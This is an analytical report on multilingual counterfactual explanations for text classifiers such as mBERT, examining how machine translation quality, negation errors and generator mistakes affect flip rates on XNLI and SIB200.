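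The values are probably flip rates, because flip rates are calculated this way and the study's other flip rates on SIB200 cover a similar range. Only two of the 15 values match the published flip rates for translated counterfactuals, so they aren't simply a copy of those. They might come from an earlier run, or from running mBERT on the back-translated English. The researchers would have to check their files to find out.

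This would also explain the negative correlation. The five lowest values all belong to Gemma, whose SIB200 translations the annotators rated at about 90 or above. Qwen's values are all high, even for its poor Hindi and Swahili translations. If the numbers are flip rates, the correlation of −0.48 means worse translations tended to go with more flips. But with only 15 values, a correlation of that size could still be due to chance.

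### A correlation close to zero

The researchers correlated translation quality with the gain in flip rate, meaning the translated any-flip rate minus the direct one. They report a correlation of 0.27 for automatic evaluation and 0.07 for human ratings. Because the correlation is weak, they credit the gains mainly to the English edits and see reason to doubt that translation is the best way to produce multilingual counterfactuals.

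The paper doesn't specify which automatic score it used. Correlating the 30 published gains with BLEU gives 0.27, so the score was probably BLEU, in which case the chrF mix-up wouldn't affect this result. The same calculation with the published human ratings gives −0.06 instead of 0.07, but both are practically zero.

A correlation of 0.27 across thirty values is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.6, even if the values are independent. These values aren't independent, because they come from only three generators and five languages, and all five translations from a generator start from the same English edits.

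Pooling the datasets also hides that the correlation between BLEU and the gain is 0.55 on SIB200 but −0.19 on XNLI. The correlation on SIB200 may have little to do with translation. German and Spanish had the highest BLEU scores with every generator, but they also had the lowest direct flip rates on SIB200, which left the most room for a gain.

The gain is an awkward measure for this purpose because it depends as much on the direct edits as on the translations. A model that is weak in Swahili will probably do badly at both editing and translating. Its low direct flip rate then makes the gain look large and can hide the harm from its poor translation. On XNLI, Qwen gained 5.4 points in Swahili, where its translations were rated 11 out of 100, and lost 3.5 points in Spanish, where they were rated 88.

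A better baseline is the flip rate of the English edits, since those are the texts that were translated. Llama's English edits on XNLI flipped 50.9% of the labels. After translation, the rate was as follows:

| Language | Any-flip rate after translation (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 50.0 | 0.35 |
| German | 47.6 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 45.1 | 0.24 |
| Swahili | 44.8 | 0.21 |
| Hindi | 44.7 | 0.22 |

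Better translations kept more of the English flip rate, apart from a tiny difference between the last two. Across all three generators, the change from the English rate has a correlation of 0.52 with BLEU and 0.28 with the human ratings on XNLI, and 0.38 and 0.01 on SIB200. These figures have the same weaknesses as the originals, so they don't prove that translation quality matters, but they do show that the finding of "almost no relationship" depends on what one subtracts.

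### Unreadable Swahili with a high flip rate

The any-flip rate can stay high even when the translation fails. Annotators gave Qwen's Swahili translations of SIB200 counterfactuals an average of 7.88 out of 100, close to "no meaning preserved". Yet 189 of the 204 translations (92.65%) changed mBERT's label, compared with 188 of the English counterfactuals they came from.

Gemma and Llama translated into Swahili far better, with ratings of 90 and 87, but had lower flip rates, so ranking the three models by flip rate alone would put the worst translator first. Gemma's flips fell from 179 sentences in English to 175 in Swahili, and Llama's from 178 to 174.

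As with the Gemma models' Bible verses, a classifier could produce such a rate by giving nearly every text the same label. Geography is the rarest topic in the test set, with 17 of the 204 sentences, according to Adelani and colleagues' topic counts. If mBERT labelled every garbled translation "geography", and its labels for the original sentences were distributed roughly like the correct ones, about 187 of the 204 (92%) would count as flips. This shows only that the observed rate is possible even if no edit had any effect.

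Some of the edits may well have worked, since one surviving word may be enough to flip the label, as it apparently was in Qwen3-8B's garbled Swahili text about travelling. The annotators saw only ten of the 204 translations, though the BLEU of 0.04 suggests that the rest were no better. The edits could have caused anywhere from very few to most of the flips.

Bad translation removes some label flips by losing the edit and adds others through damaged wording, so the total may barely change. Suppose 90 of 100 English edits change the label, and a good translation preserves all 90 flips. A bad translation loses the edit in 40 of those 90 cases, but its wording changes the label in 35 of the 40 anyway. It also changes the label in 5 of the 10 cases where the English edit had failed. The total is still 50 + 35 + 5 = 90.

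In this invented example, both translations have the same any-flip rate and the same gain, so neither measure correlates with translation quality. Still, 40 of the 90 flips from the bad translation have nothing to do with the edit, which makes them worthless or misleading as explanations. We would therefore expect a correlation near zero if translation hardly mattered, but also if it did a lot of damage that the flip rate can't measure.

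Something similar may have happened on XNLI. Qwen's Swahili translations were rated 11, but their flip rate was only 1.7 points below the English one. Llama's were rated 80, and their flip rate was 6.1 points below. Qwen's translations are unlikely to have preserved more of the edits.

### How well models translate low-resource languages now

Qwen2.5-7B's Swahili is a poor guide to what the best systems can do. In the same study, annotators rated Gemma3-27B's Swahili about as highly as its German. Results are more uneven for languages with less available text than Swahili.

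The most thorough human evaluation comes from WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation that runs a competition between systems. In 2025, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. The organisers had deliberately picked difficult texts, mostly whole paragraphs, so the scores may understate how well systems translate single sentences. Kocmi and colleagues report these averages for the best system in each language, translating from English:

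| Language | Human score of the best system |
|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 94.5 |
| Ukrainian | 90.9 |
| Chinese | 90.5 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 |
| Estonian | 84.9 |
| Italian | 82.1 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 82.0 |
| Maasai | 11.5 |

They warn against comparing the scores between languages, since the annotators and systems differed. Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal with little training data, scored higher than Italian, but machines are unlikely to translate into it better. The Maasai score is also uncertain, because its four annotators agreed poorly (a correlation of 0.17). But a gap of 70 points is too large for strict annotators alone to explain. No system in the evaluation could translate adequately into Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, and a counterfactual translated into it would probably be no more useful than Qwen's Swahili counterfactuals.

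Automatic scores are least reliable for the languages where people need them most. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers didn't trust the learned metrics and used only chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts word matches. The metrics could also be misleading for other languages. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it well below the best systems.

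The figures for 2026 come from language models acting as judges. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) presents a translation model from Cohere and compares it with others on that year's WMT texts. The new model scored 83.6 out of 100, compared with 70.0 for Cohere's 2025 translation model. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 79.5, and Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion, scored 61.9. So translation has improved quickly, but open models of similar size still differ a lot.

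Smaller models do worse. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which also uses a language model as judge, ranked GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models such as Qwen 3.5-9B near the bottom. Most of the generators in the counterfactual studies are similarly small. A study in *Proceedings for the Ninth Workshop on Technologies for Machine Translation* (2026) tested several small language models on six minority varieties from Italy, including Sardinian and Friulan. The models struggled to translate both into and out of these varieties, and training one of them further did not improve on plain prompting.

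When the Cohere team trained their model by rewarding translations that a language model rated highly, the trained model's quality fell in a few low-resource languages. They attribute this to the rating model's weakness in those languages. Their final model covers 50 languages, but not Swahili or any other language native to sub-Saharan Africa.

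## Experiments on translation alone: label changes when nothing was edited

Neither of the two counterfactual studies machine-translated its unedited texts to see how many labels would change. Other researchers have come close to doing so, mostly to learn how far to trust translated benchmarks. They found that translation changes labels even on unedited text, and that the effect tends to be larger in languages such as Swahili and Urdu than in Spanish or German. They used other classifiers and translators, so we can't tell from their results how many flips in the counterfactual studies were due to translation.

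### A minimum from mBERT's accuracy

The accuracy scores in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* imply that mBERT labels at least 29% of the parallel XNLI pairs differently in English and Swahili. Both versions of a pair have the same official label, so mBERT has labeled them differently whenever it gets only one right.

Let a be the share it gets right in English and b the share it gets right in Swahili. At most b of the pairs can be right in both languages, so at least a − b are right only in English:

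share with different labels ≥ a − b = 81.57% − 52.25% = 29.32%

There is also a maximum. At least a + b − 100%, or 33.82%, of the pairs must be right in both languages and so have the same label. The labels can therefore differ on at most 66.18%. Both limits assume that the two scores come from the same parallel pairs, as is usual with XNLI. For all five languages, the limits are:

| Language | Labelled differently from English, at least (%) | At most (%) |
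|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6.8 | 43.7 |
| German | 10.0 | 46.9 |
| Arabic | 16.7 | 53.5 |
| Hindi | 21.7 | 58.6 |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 66.2 |

There are two causes behind the 29.3%. The Swahili text may differ from the English in meaning or wording, or mBERT may be worse at Swahili. The second cause clearly matters a lot, because a better classifier does much better on the same translations. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, report that XLM-R labelled 72.7% of the Swahili pairs correctly. So for at least 20% of the pairs, the Swahili was good enough for XLM-R to label correctly, but mBERT got it wrong.

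The minimum also bears on the open question of which originals the counterfactual study compared its translations with. If mBERT's original labels had come from the English texts, we would expect many more flips in Swahili than in Spanish on XNLI. The flip rates were about the same for Gemma3-27B (43.0% and 42.7%) and lower in Swahili for the other two generators. This is some evidence that the original labels came from texts in the same language as the translations.

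### The same pairs translated by a professional and by a machine

Agrawal and colleagues trained XLM-R on English inference pairs and tested it on several versions of XNLI. One was the professional translation that comes with the dataset. For another, they ran the unedited English pairs through Google Translate. These are the two texts that a translation-only control compares, although the researchers' aim was to find mistakes by the professional translators. They also translated the machine translations back into English. XLM-R got 89.3% of the original English pairs right, and its accuracy on the other versions was:

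| Language | Professional translation (%) | Machine translation (%) | Machine translation, then back into English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.8 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| German | 83.4 | 85.9 | 86.5 |
| Arabic | 79.2 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| Hindi | 77.2 | 82.1 | 85.1 |
| Urdu | 74.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| Swahili | 72.7 | 77.3 | 83.6 |

Replacing the professional Swahili translation with the machine translation raised accuracy by 4.6 points, so at least 4.6% of the labels changed. The minimum is 7.8% in Urdu and 1.1% in Spanish. The true figures are probably much higher, because accuracy stays the same when one label goes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, or when a label changes from one wrong answer to another. Given the Swahili totals, up to 50% of the labels could have changed. Anyone who still has the predictions could count the exact number of changes.

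In the last column, the classifier reads English both times, so XLM-R's weakness in Swahili doesn't affect the comparison. Its accuracy still fell from 89.3% to 83.6% after the text was translated into Swahili and back, so between 5.7% and 27.1% of the labels changed. This probably overstates the damage from a single translation, although the second translation can also repair errors made by the first. Accuracy fell further, to 79.4%, when the translator was NLLB, an open translation model, so at least 9.9% of the labels changed.

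XLM-R did better on the machine translations than on the professional ones in all 14 languages. This could affect how translated counterfactuals are scored. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a professional Swahili translation of a sentence pair as neutral, but correctly labels a machine translation of the same pair as entailment. If the machine translation also contains an edit that has no effect, the any-flip rate still counts it as a valid counterfactual, even though the label change only corrects the classifier's error.

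### Professional translations that no longer fit their labels

Agrawal and colleagues suspected that the professional translations contained errors and asked native speakers to relabel samples of 200 pairs. The new labels matched the official ones for 90.5% of the English pairs, 66.5% of the Hindi pairs and 60% of the Urdu pairs. For machine translations, the figures were 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu.

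In one Hindi example, the English premise is "I'll call you back in about an hour, he says", and the hypothesis, that he said they were done speaking, contradicts it. The Hindi hypothesis is only that they were speaking. XLM-R labelled the pair an entailment, which is reasonable for the Hindi text but counts as an error.

Part of the drop may have come from the relabelling. Annotators agreed with each other less in Hindi (a Cohen's kappa of 0.43) and Urdu (0.37) than in English (0.64), and they often disagreed about whether a sentence pair was neutral. Each sample also contained different sentence pairs. The difference between professional and machine translations within one language is therefore better evidence than the difference between languages.

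These results qualify the reassuring French check by Conneau and colleagues, who recovered nearly as many labels in French as in English. They also suggest that mBERT's 60% accuracy on Hindi is partly due to the dataset. The minimum figures for label changes are unaffected because they require only that both versions have the same official label, whether or not it still fits. Agrawal and colleagues did not have the Swahili pairs relabelled, so we don't know how many of those labels are wrong.

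### Entailments that turn neutral

A translation can keep the meaning of a premise and its hypothesis and still change the label a classifier gives them. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) traced one such effect to the separate translation of premises and hypotheses in XNLI.

Translation can remove the words that a premise and hypothesis share. The premise "The committee approved the plan" and the hypothesis "The plan was approved" share "approved" and "plan". One German translator might write "Der Ausschuss billigte den Plan" for the premise, and another "Das Vorhaben wurde genehmigt" for the hypothesis. Both translations are fine, and the premise still entails the hypothesis, but the German sentences have no content words in common. Inference models tend to predict entailment when two texts share many words, so they are more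 likely to mislabel the German pair.

The predictions that Artetxe and his co-authors counted fit this explanation. In XNLI, each of the three labels is correct for a third of the pairs. XLM-R, trained on English, predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English pairs but for an average of 27.0% in the other 14 languages. The neutral share rose from 33.2% to 37.8%. On average, at least 5.4% of the pairs had a different label after translation, and the net shift was mostly from entailment to neutral.

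The model's weaker knowledge of the other languages might produce the same pattern, but two further experiments make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the first, the researchers translated the English training pairs into Finnish and back, one sentence at a time, and trained XLM-R on the resulting English. This taught the model nothing about Hindi or Swahili, but its predictions in the 14 other languages were 33.1% entailment and 32.9% neutral, close to the correct shares, and its average accuracy across all 15 languages rose from 81.0% to 83.2%.

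For the second experiment, native speakers wrote 2,490 inference pairs in Spanish, which were then translated into English both professionally and by machine. XLM-R's accuracy fell from 81.0% on the Spanish originals to 77.5% on the professional translations and 78.5% on the machine translations. XLM-R is strongest in English, so its accuracy should have risen if only language skill mattered.

Systematic shifts like this one can inflate the target-flip rate as well as the any-flip rate. In the XNLI counterfactual experiments, the generators changed only the premise. If the researchers then paired the machine-translated premise with the dataset's own hypothesis, the two sentences came from different translators, and their wording may have overlapped even less than before. That alone could change the label from entailment to neutral. If neutral was the requested label, this would count as a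 success even in the stricter target-flip rate.

The accuracy figures are for models from 2019, and stronger models should depend less on shared words. But these counterfactuals are supposed to explain mBERT, which is even older.

### How one changed word can alter the rest of a translation

The texts so far were translated unedited. Counterfactuals add a further problem, because a small edit can cause the translator to reword parts of the sentence that the edit left alone. In *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Fadaee and Monz (2020) report that their system mistranslated the German sentence "Ich bin erleichtert und bescheiden" as "I am easier and modest", although "erleichtert" means "relieved". When they inserted "sehr" (very) before "bescheiden", the system produced "I am relieved and very modest".

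The German sentences differ by one word, and the English ones differ in two places. The way such systems work suggests how this happens:

1. The system turns each German word into a vector that also depends on the words around it. Adding "sehr" near the end therefore slightly changes the vector for "erleichtert".
2. It writes the English one piece at a time. After "I am", both "easier" and "relieved" are possible continuations, and if their probabilities are close, a small change is enough to reverse their order.
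3. Each new piece depends on the English already written, so a different choice early in the sentence can affect everything after it.

In a longer example, a German news item describes a road accident involving a coach with 43 elderly passengers. When 43 was changed to 45, the translation described an accident involving "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger" and omitted the elderly passengers and the name of the town. A topic classifier might well change the item's label from travel to sports, and someone comparing only the German sentences would then conclude that the label depended on the number.

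Fadaee and Monz made 10,000 such variants of German and English test sentences by deleting a common adverb, changing a number by up to five, inserting a frequent word, or swapping "he" and "she". They called a change in the translation major if it involved more than ten word pieces and spanned a stretch of more than ten. Major changes occurred in 13% of the variants with a Transformer, the design that today's language models also use, and in 18% with an older type of network. People who compared 400 of the cases found that the edit had changed the translation's quality in 19% of them for the Transformer and 26% for the older network.

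Those percentages come from older, small systems trained for a single language pair, and current language models are probably steadier. But they also write translations one piece at a time, so an edit can still affect distant words. The experiment deliberately left out negation, because adding a "not" can legitimately restructure a whole sentence, and it also left out the large edits that language models often make.

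A translation-only control can't catch rewording that translation introduces only when the text has been edited, but some of Fadaee and Monz's variants would be a useful extra check. Changing a number or dropping an adverb rarely changes a sentence's topic, so if the label flips after translation, the rewording is a likely cause.

Software engineers have developed automatic tests based on a similar idea. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (2019) generates sentences similar to a given one, translates them all, and reports the variants whose translations differ most in grammatical structure from the original's translation. The test doesn't require anyone to supply a correct translation. According to *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024), later methods check whether translation preserves logical relations and quantifiers, or try to repair the errors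 they find.

For counterfactuals, a structural test would catch the 45-year-old coach but probably not the switch from "easier" to "relieved", since both are adjectives in the same position. It also needs software that can analyse the target language's grammar, which is harder to find for Swahili than for German.

### Lost negations and reversed sentiment

Some translation errors reverse the meaning of a sentence while leaving nearly all its words in place. Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, examined the best systems from the 2018 and 2019 WMT competitions and described several kinds of negation error. A system may omit the negation. For example, a Turkish sentence telling people not to run for office if they can't take criticism from voters became "if you can't take criticism from voters, you're a candidate for state duty". A system may also reverse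 the meaning less obviously, as when a Lithuanian request to overturn an acquittal became a request to lift a conviction. In other cases, it may attach the negation to the wrong part of the sentence.

The researchers then compared human ratings of translations with and without negation. The ratings were standardised, so that 0 was an annotator's average score and 1 was one standard deviation above it. For the best systems translating from English in 2018, they were:

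| Translation from English into | Without negation | With negation |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.308 | 0.094 |
| Estonian | 0.569 | 0.439 |
| Russian | 0.371 | 0.245 |
| Czech | 0.599 | 0.574 |
| Chinese | 0.218 | 0.229 |
| German | 0.646 | 0.689 |
| Finnish | 0.512 | 0.569 |

Hossain and colleagues report quality reductions of more than 60%, but percentages mean little on a scale where zero is just the average. The drop for Turkish is about a fifth of a standard deviation. In three of the seven languages, sentences with negation scored higher. The ratings also cover whole sentences, so they don't show how often the negation itself was mistranslated.

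Newer models make far fewer of these errors, at least in languages with plenty of text. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on short sentences such as "She is not at the store". Out of 100 negated sentences translated from English into Vietnamese, the models kept the negation in 96 to 100. From French into English, they kept it in 99 or 100.

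Chinese-to-English translation had the lowest counts, 89 to 97, but most of the apparent failures there were harmless. The automatic check looked for words like "not", so it rejected translations such as "unclear" for "not clear". When the researchers read the 49 failures in a second set of Chinese sentences, they found that 44 were translations of this kind.

They also built a harder test from 216 longer sentences in FLORES-200, the collection from which SIB200 takes its texts. According to a language model judge, the translations nearly always kept the negation, though slightly less often than they kept an affirmative sentence affirmative. The test may be somewhat easy, because the researchers included a sentence only if its negated version was natural and unambiguous in all four languages. Even so, translation into French, Vietnamese or Chinese should now usually preserve a plain "not"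 added by an edit.

The study doesn't include Swahili, and its result can't be extended to Qwen2.5-7B's Swahili translations, in which native speakers found almost no meaning. One of the study's side experiments suggests how weak translators might fail. When the researchers added random noise to a model's internal representation of the sentence, negations disappeared in up to 8% of cases, but no new ones appeared. If weak translators behave the same way, they will more often drop a negation the generator wrote than add one, and the any-flip rate will miss some edits that would have worked.

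Translation can also reverse sentiment. Agrawal and colleagues found an Urdu pair in XNLI in which "a pretty scary day" had become a beautiful day. The translator had apparently read "pretty" as an adjective and dropped "scary". The hypothesis, that it was a relaxing day, contradicts the English premise but not the Urdu one, and XLM-R labelled the Urdu pair neutral. A sentiment classifier would presumably have labelled the English premise negative and the Urdu one positive. Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko had already studied in 2016 how translation alters sentiment labels in Arabic text.

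### What translation errors cost recent models

Benchmarks translated with modern systems still contain errors that change the answer. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied test questions that the translation service DeepL translated into European languages. In a French item, "Wrong", meant as a moral judgement, became "Faux", which means factually false. In a Danish item, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. In a Slovenian item, feet became metres, which made the calculation wrong. In each case, a model had answered the English question correctly and the translated one incorrectly.

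The researchers had language models mark the errors in 651 translated items and compared the marks with the answers of eight other models. They accounted for whether a model had solved the English version, whether the English itself was odd, and the item's language and test. Models were about 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error. Among items that a model had solved in English, the difference was 6 to 11 points.

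This is a correlation, so some of the difference may have other causes. For example, an item with complicated wording may be both harder to translate and harder to answer in a foreign language. But the size of the effect is plausible, and 63% of the answers were to items in which GPT-5.2 marked at least one error. Together, these figures imply a loss of about 4.3 points in overall accuracy.

The errors hardly affected the ranking of the eight models, since all of them lost about the same amount. All eight were tested on the same DeepL translations, whereas each generator in the counterfactual studies translated its own edits. The errors in those studies therefore differ from one generator to the next and can distort comparisons between them.

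Automatic tools don't yet find these errors reliably enough to replace a human reader. Thellmann and colleagues had professional translators and linguists mark errors in 225 items in nine languages, then tested several automatic systems against their marks. The best system, GPT-5.2, found 44% of the marked passages. A large version of XCOMET, the metric that the counterfactual study used to score translations, found 32%. Only one professional marked each language, so we don't know how closely two would have agreed, and some of the misses may be matters of opinion. Still, if an automatic tool finds no errors, that is only weak evidence that the translation preserved the edit.

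### The same label for different reasons

Even when a translation is correct and the label stays the same, the classifier may base its decision on different words. Agrawal and colleagues looked at this through XLM-R's attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each word when it processes a text. They took English pairs that XLM-R had labelled correctly, matched the English words with their translations, and measured how far the words with above-average attention corresponded:

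| Language | Overlap with English, professional translation | Overlap with English, machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Swahili | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Hindi | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Urdu | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The overlap was much lower in Swahili, Hindi and Urdu than in French, regardless of the translation. Some of the gap may come from the program that matched the words, which probably works better for French. Attention also doesn't reliably show what a decision depended on. A better test would be to make the same edit in both languages and see whether it changes the label in both.

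The reliability of other explanation methods also depends on the model. Zhao and Aletras (2024) compared the word scores that attribution methods produce for multilingual and single-language models in five languages, and found that the faithfulness of the scores differed between the two kinds of model. The larger the multilingual model, the less faithful its scores were compared with those for its single-language counterpart. Zhao and Aletras suspected that the way each model splits words into pieces was partly responsible.

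In the translated route, the generator chooses its edit based on the English sentence. If the classifier relies on different words in Swahili than in English, the edit may change words that had little to do with the original decision, even when the translation is flawless.

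## Human reading of the output: recurring errors and differing edits

Flip rates don't measure how a counterfactual is worded. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, the researchers also read some of their generators' output and sorted the faults into four types. Some of these faults can change mBERT's label, so a faulty counterfactual can pass for a successful explanation. The printed examples also show how easily an English translation can mislead someone who checks the output without knowing the language.

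### Four recurring errors

The four types of error are unchanged copies, added negations, self-contradictions and output in the wrong language. The researchers looked for them only in direct counterfactuals, which excludes the garbled translations described earlier. Software could find the copies and the wrong-language output, but people had to read the output to find negations and contradictions, which the researchers call highly time-consuming. They give no rates for these last two types, yet describe copying as by far the most common error.

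Unchanged copies of the input made up an average of 6.7% of the output on SIB200 and 2.1% on XNLI. They were more common in English and Spanish on SIB200, and in Hindi and Swahili on XNLI. In one Swahili pair from XNLI, the premise is a short goodbye, and the generator returned it word for word. A copy can't change the label, so the attempt fails. Someone who sees only the failure may conclude that mBERT's decision is hard to shift, although nobody tested an edit.

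Copying matters most for the SIB200 results. About 15% of the direct counterfactuals for SIB200 left mBERT's label unchanged, averaged over the three generators and six languages. If the copying rate covers the same texts, copies account for more than 40% of those failures, compared with less than 4% on XNLI, where 59% of the attempts failed.

The other printed copy shows a different mistake. The Spanish premise is a question about whether someone camps in nature, and the hypothesis is a question about whether they attended a camp. The generator should have edited the premise, but it returned the hypothesis. A sentence always entails itself, so mBERT will probably label the new pair an entailment. A user might conclude that the original wording about camping had prevented this label, but copying the hypothesis would have the same effect on almost any pair. A program that compares the output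 only with the premise would miss the error.

The contradictory XNLI prompt may have caused some of the copying. Both printed pairs already look neutral, so a generator that followed the stray request for a neutral relation would have had nothing to change.

In one Arabic example, the edit adds a negation. The speaker went back to their desk in the original premise but did not go back in the edited one. The hypothesis is that they went back and sat down because their boss told them to. The researchers report that such edits often fail to produce the requested label. Here the edited premise does contradict the hypothesis, so the edit is a mistake only if the requested label was something other than contradiction. If mBERT's label changes to contradiction, a user will probably conclude that the decision depended on the speaker's return. But mBERT may be treating "not" as a sign of contradiction.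 Adding an irrelevant negation, such as "it wasn't raining", would help distinguish these explanations.

In a German example of self-contradiction, the premise is that some people were called to see what was flying, and the hypothesis is that they were told not to look outside. The generator kept the whole premise and added that they weren't allowed to look outside. The researchers object that the people are now both called to look and forbidden to. The added sentence also nearly repeats the hypothesis, which is a bigger problem for an explanation. If the label changes to entailment, a user may think that mBERT weighed the two statements and believed the second. The edit shows that adding the hypothesis is enough to change the label, but it reveals almost nothing about which original words led to the old one.

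The generators rarely wrote in the wrong language for English, German and Spanish, but they often did for Arabic and Swahili, frequently answering in English. One Swahili premise became "Yes, the group is continuing/carrying on", with two alternative wordings left in. mBERT then receives an English premise with a Swahili hypothesis. A user would conclude that the label changed because the group is continuing, but the switch to English may have changed it.

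On SIB200, the prompt may contribute to these errors. It names the language of the input but then asks for the edited sentence "in language", apparently with the language's name missing, and its worked example is in English. Training can also reduce such errors. In *MACRO*, Wang and colleagues used it to cut both copying and wrong-language output by roughly half.

### Comparing edits across languages

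The researchers also tested whether the generators make the same changes in every language. They measured the embedding similarity between direct counterfactuals, for example between the German and Swahili edits of the same sentence. They then translated the edits back into English and measured the similarity again. Both times, the English, German and Spanish edits resembled one another, while the Swahili and Arabic edits were less similar to them.

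The scores were much lower after back-translation, which is odd because two edits that make the same changes should look more alike once both are in English. Errors in back-translation could explain the drop, or the encoder may be more sensitive to small differences within one language than between two.

Either way, the measure compares whole texts rather than edits. Two parallel sentences are similar before anyone touches them, and a pair of unchanged copies would count as perfectly consistent editing. English and Spanish, which had more copies on SIB200, may owe some of their similarity to this. It would be better to subtract the similarity of the originals. If x₁ and x₂ are the same sentence in two languages, and x′₁ and x′₂ are the edited versions, then

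change in similarity = similarity(x′₁, x′₂) − similarity(x₁, x₂)

The result should be close to zero when both edits make the same change, because the edited sentences are still translations of each other, and negative when the edits differ.

The classifier is unlikely to be the main reason the edits differ, because the generators receive only the label mBERT gave the original text. For the same reason, even identical edits in six languages wouldn't show that mBERT relies on the same words in each. But mBERT can affect the edits indirectly when it labels two versions of a sentence differently, because the generator then starts from a different label in each language and may replace different words.

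The encoder is probably the reason for Swahili's low scores, since its multilingual training didn't cover the language and it scored even the unedited Swahili texts low. In *MACRO*, Wang and colleagues used the same encoder and found that the Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic edits were fairly similar to those in English, German and Russian. Only Swahili scored low throughout. They suggest that the amount of training data for each language plays a role, but the encoder's language coverage would explain the same pattern.

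The encoder is a less likely cause for Arabic because it covers that language. The suspected mix-up with Acehnese could explain the low Arabic scores on SIB200, but not any differences on XNLI.

Some evidence suggests that the generator matters too. After Wang and colleagues trained their models to write better counterfactuals, similarity rose for every pair of languages on SIB200, although the encoder was the same. But the training also rewarded small edits, and two edited sentences that stay closer to their parallel originals also stay closer to each other, even if the edits have nothing in common.

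The encoder reads the back-translated edits in English, so its weakness in Swahili does not affect them. Swahili still scored lower, which suggests a problem with the generator's edits or with the translation back into English. Back-translating the unedited Swahili sentences as well would help separate these two causes.

### One sports sentence in six languages

The SIB200 sentence about the footballer Vidal makes it possible to compare the edits directly. The English original is "28-year-old Vidal had joined Barça three seasons ago, from Sevilla", and the generator had to change the topic from sports to travel. In English translation, the main changes were:

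| Language of the edit | "joined" became | "Barça" became | "three seasons ago" became |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | visited | Barcelona | three years ago |
| German | travelled to | Barcelona | three years ago |
| Spanish | travelled to | Barcelona | three years ago |
| Hindi | came on a trip to | Barcelona | three years ago |
| Swahili | travelled to | Barcelona | (unchanged) |
| Arabic | travelled to | Europe | last summer |

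The researchers use this example to show that the generators edit English, German and Spanish in similar ways, probably because the languages have similar structures and vocabulary. The Hindi edit makes the same three changes, however. This is only one sentence, but it suggests that the generators can use the same strategy beyond closely related European languages.

The Swahili edit keeps "misimu mitatu" ("three seasons"). The researchers see this as a failure to remove sports content and say it leaves the topic ambiguous, but it could be the best explanation of the six. If mBERT's label changed to travel, the edit shows that "misimu" didn't need to be replaced. The edits that make all three changes can't show this. If the label didn't change, replacing "misimu" with "miaka" ("years") and running mBERT again would show whether that word kept the label from changing.

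The Arabic edit, which describes a 28-day trip from Dubai, has little to do with the original sentence. If the input was Acehnese, the generator may have picked up the number and the name, which are easy to recognise, and "last summer" may come from the input's word for "season", which looks much like the Arabic one. A user would learn nothing from this edit about why mBERT chose "sports". Giving the generator the same sentence in standard Arabic would be a simple test of whether Dubai reflects a geographic bias.

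### Reading edits through a translation

The researchers write that the Swahili edit retains "three reasons". The figure has "misimu mitatu" in both Swahili sentences, and the English translation printed with them correctly has "three seasons". "Three reasons" would be "sababu tatu". The English words differ by one letter, so this is probably a misprint. But an auditor who had only that English phrase would think the generator had left a meaningless remark about reasons in the sentence, and couldn't guess that the dispute was about a football season.

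A correct translation can also hide an edit. In the Spanish original, Vidal comes "del Sevilla" (from the football club), while in the counterfactual he comes "de Sevilla" (from the city). The generator removed a reference to sports by deleting one letter, but in both English translations he comes from Seville.

The reverse happens in the Arabic example with the negation. The generator only negated the sentence and chose a different verb for going back. The Arabic noun is the same in both sentences, but it can mean either "desk" or "office", and in English the speaker first "went back" to a desk and then "didn't return" to an office.

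The most misleading case is a Hindi pair that the researchers give as an example of self-contradiction. In the English premise, the speaker says "i just like funny shows mostly". The Hindi translator apparently took "just like" to mean "exactly like", so the Hindi premise only compares something to comedy programmes. The generator then added that the speaker doesn't like watching funny shows. To someone reading English, it seems to have reversed the speaker's opinion, but the Hindi premise contained no such opinion. The translation of the edit also turns "funny shows" into "it", so the speaker seems to call something very funny and then dislike watching it, which is a stronger contradiction than anything in the Hindi.

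The figure compares the translated edit with the dataset's English sentence, which is not a translation of the Hindi. An auditor should instead translate both the Hindi original and its counterfactual into English with the same translator, then compare the results. This would have exposed the problem with "like" and might have kept "desk" from becoming "office" in the Arabic example. It would still miss the change in the Spanish club example. A simple program can catch that by marking every character that differs between the two sentences in the original language. An auditor who knows no Spanish would then at least see that "del" had changed and could ask a Spanish speaker why.

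Output in the wrong language is the easiest error to overlook in translation. When the generator produces English instead of Swahili, the English translation is identical to the output, so nothing looks wrong.

### What user studies have tested

Neither multilingual study tested whether readers understand the classifier better after seeing a counterfactual. The native speakers in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* rated only the translations. In *MACRO*, Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of such a test to their budget and the difficulty of finding native speakers of low-resource languages. The closest evidence comes from studies in English, which have mostly asked people for their opinions of the explanations.

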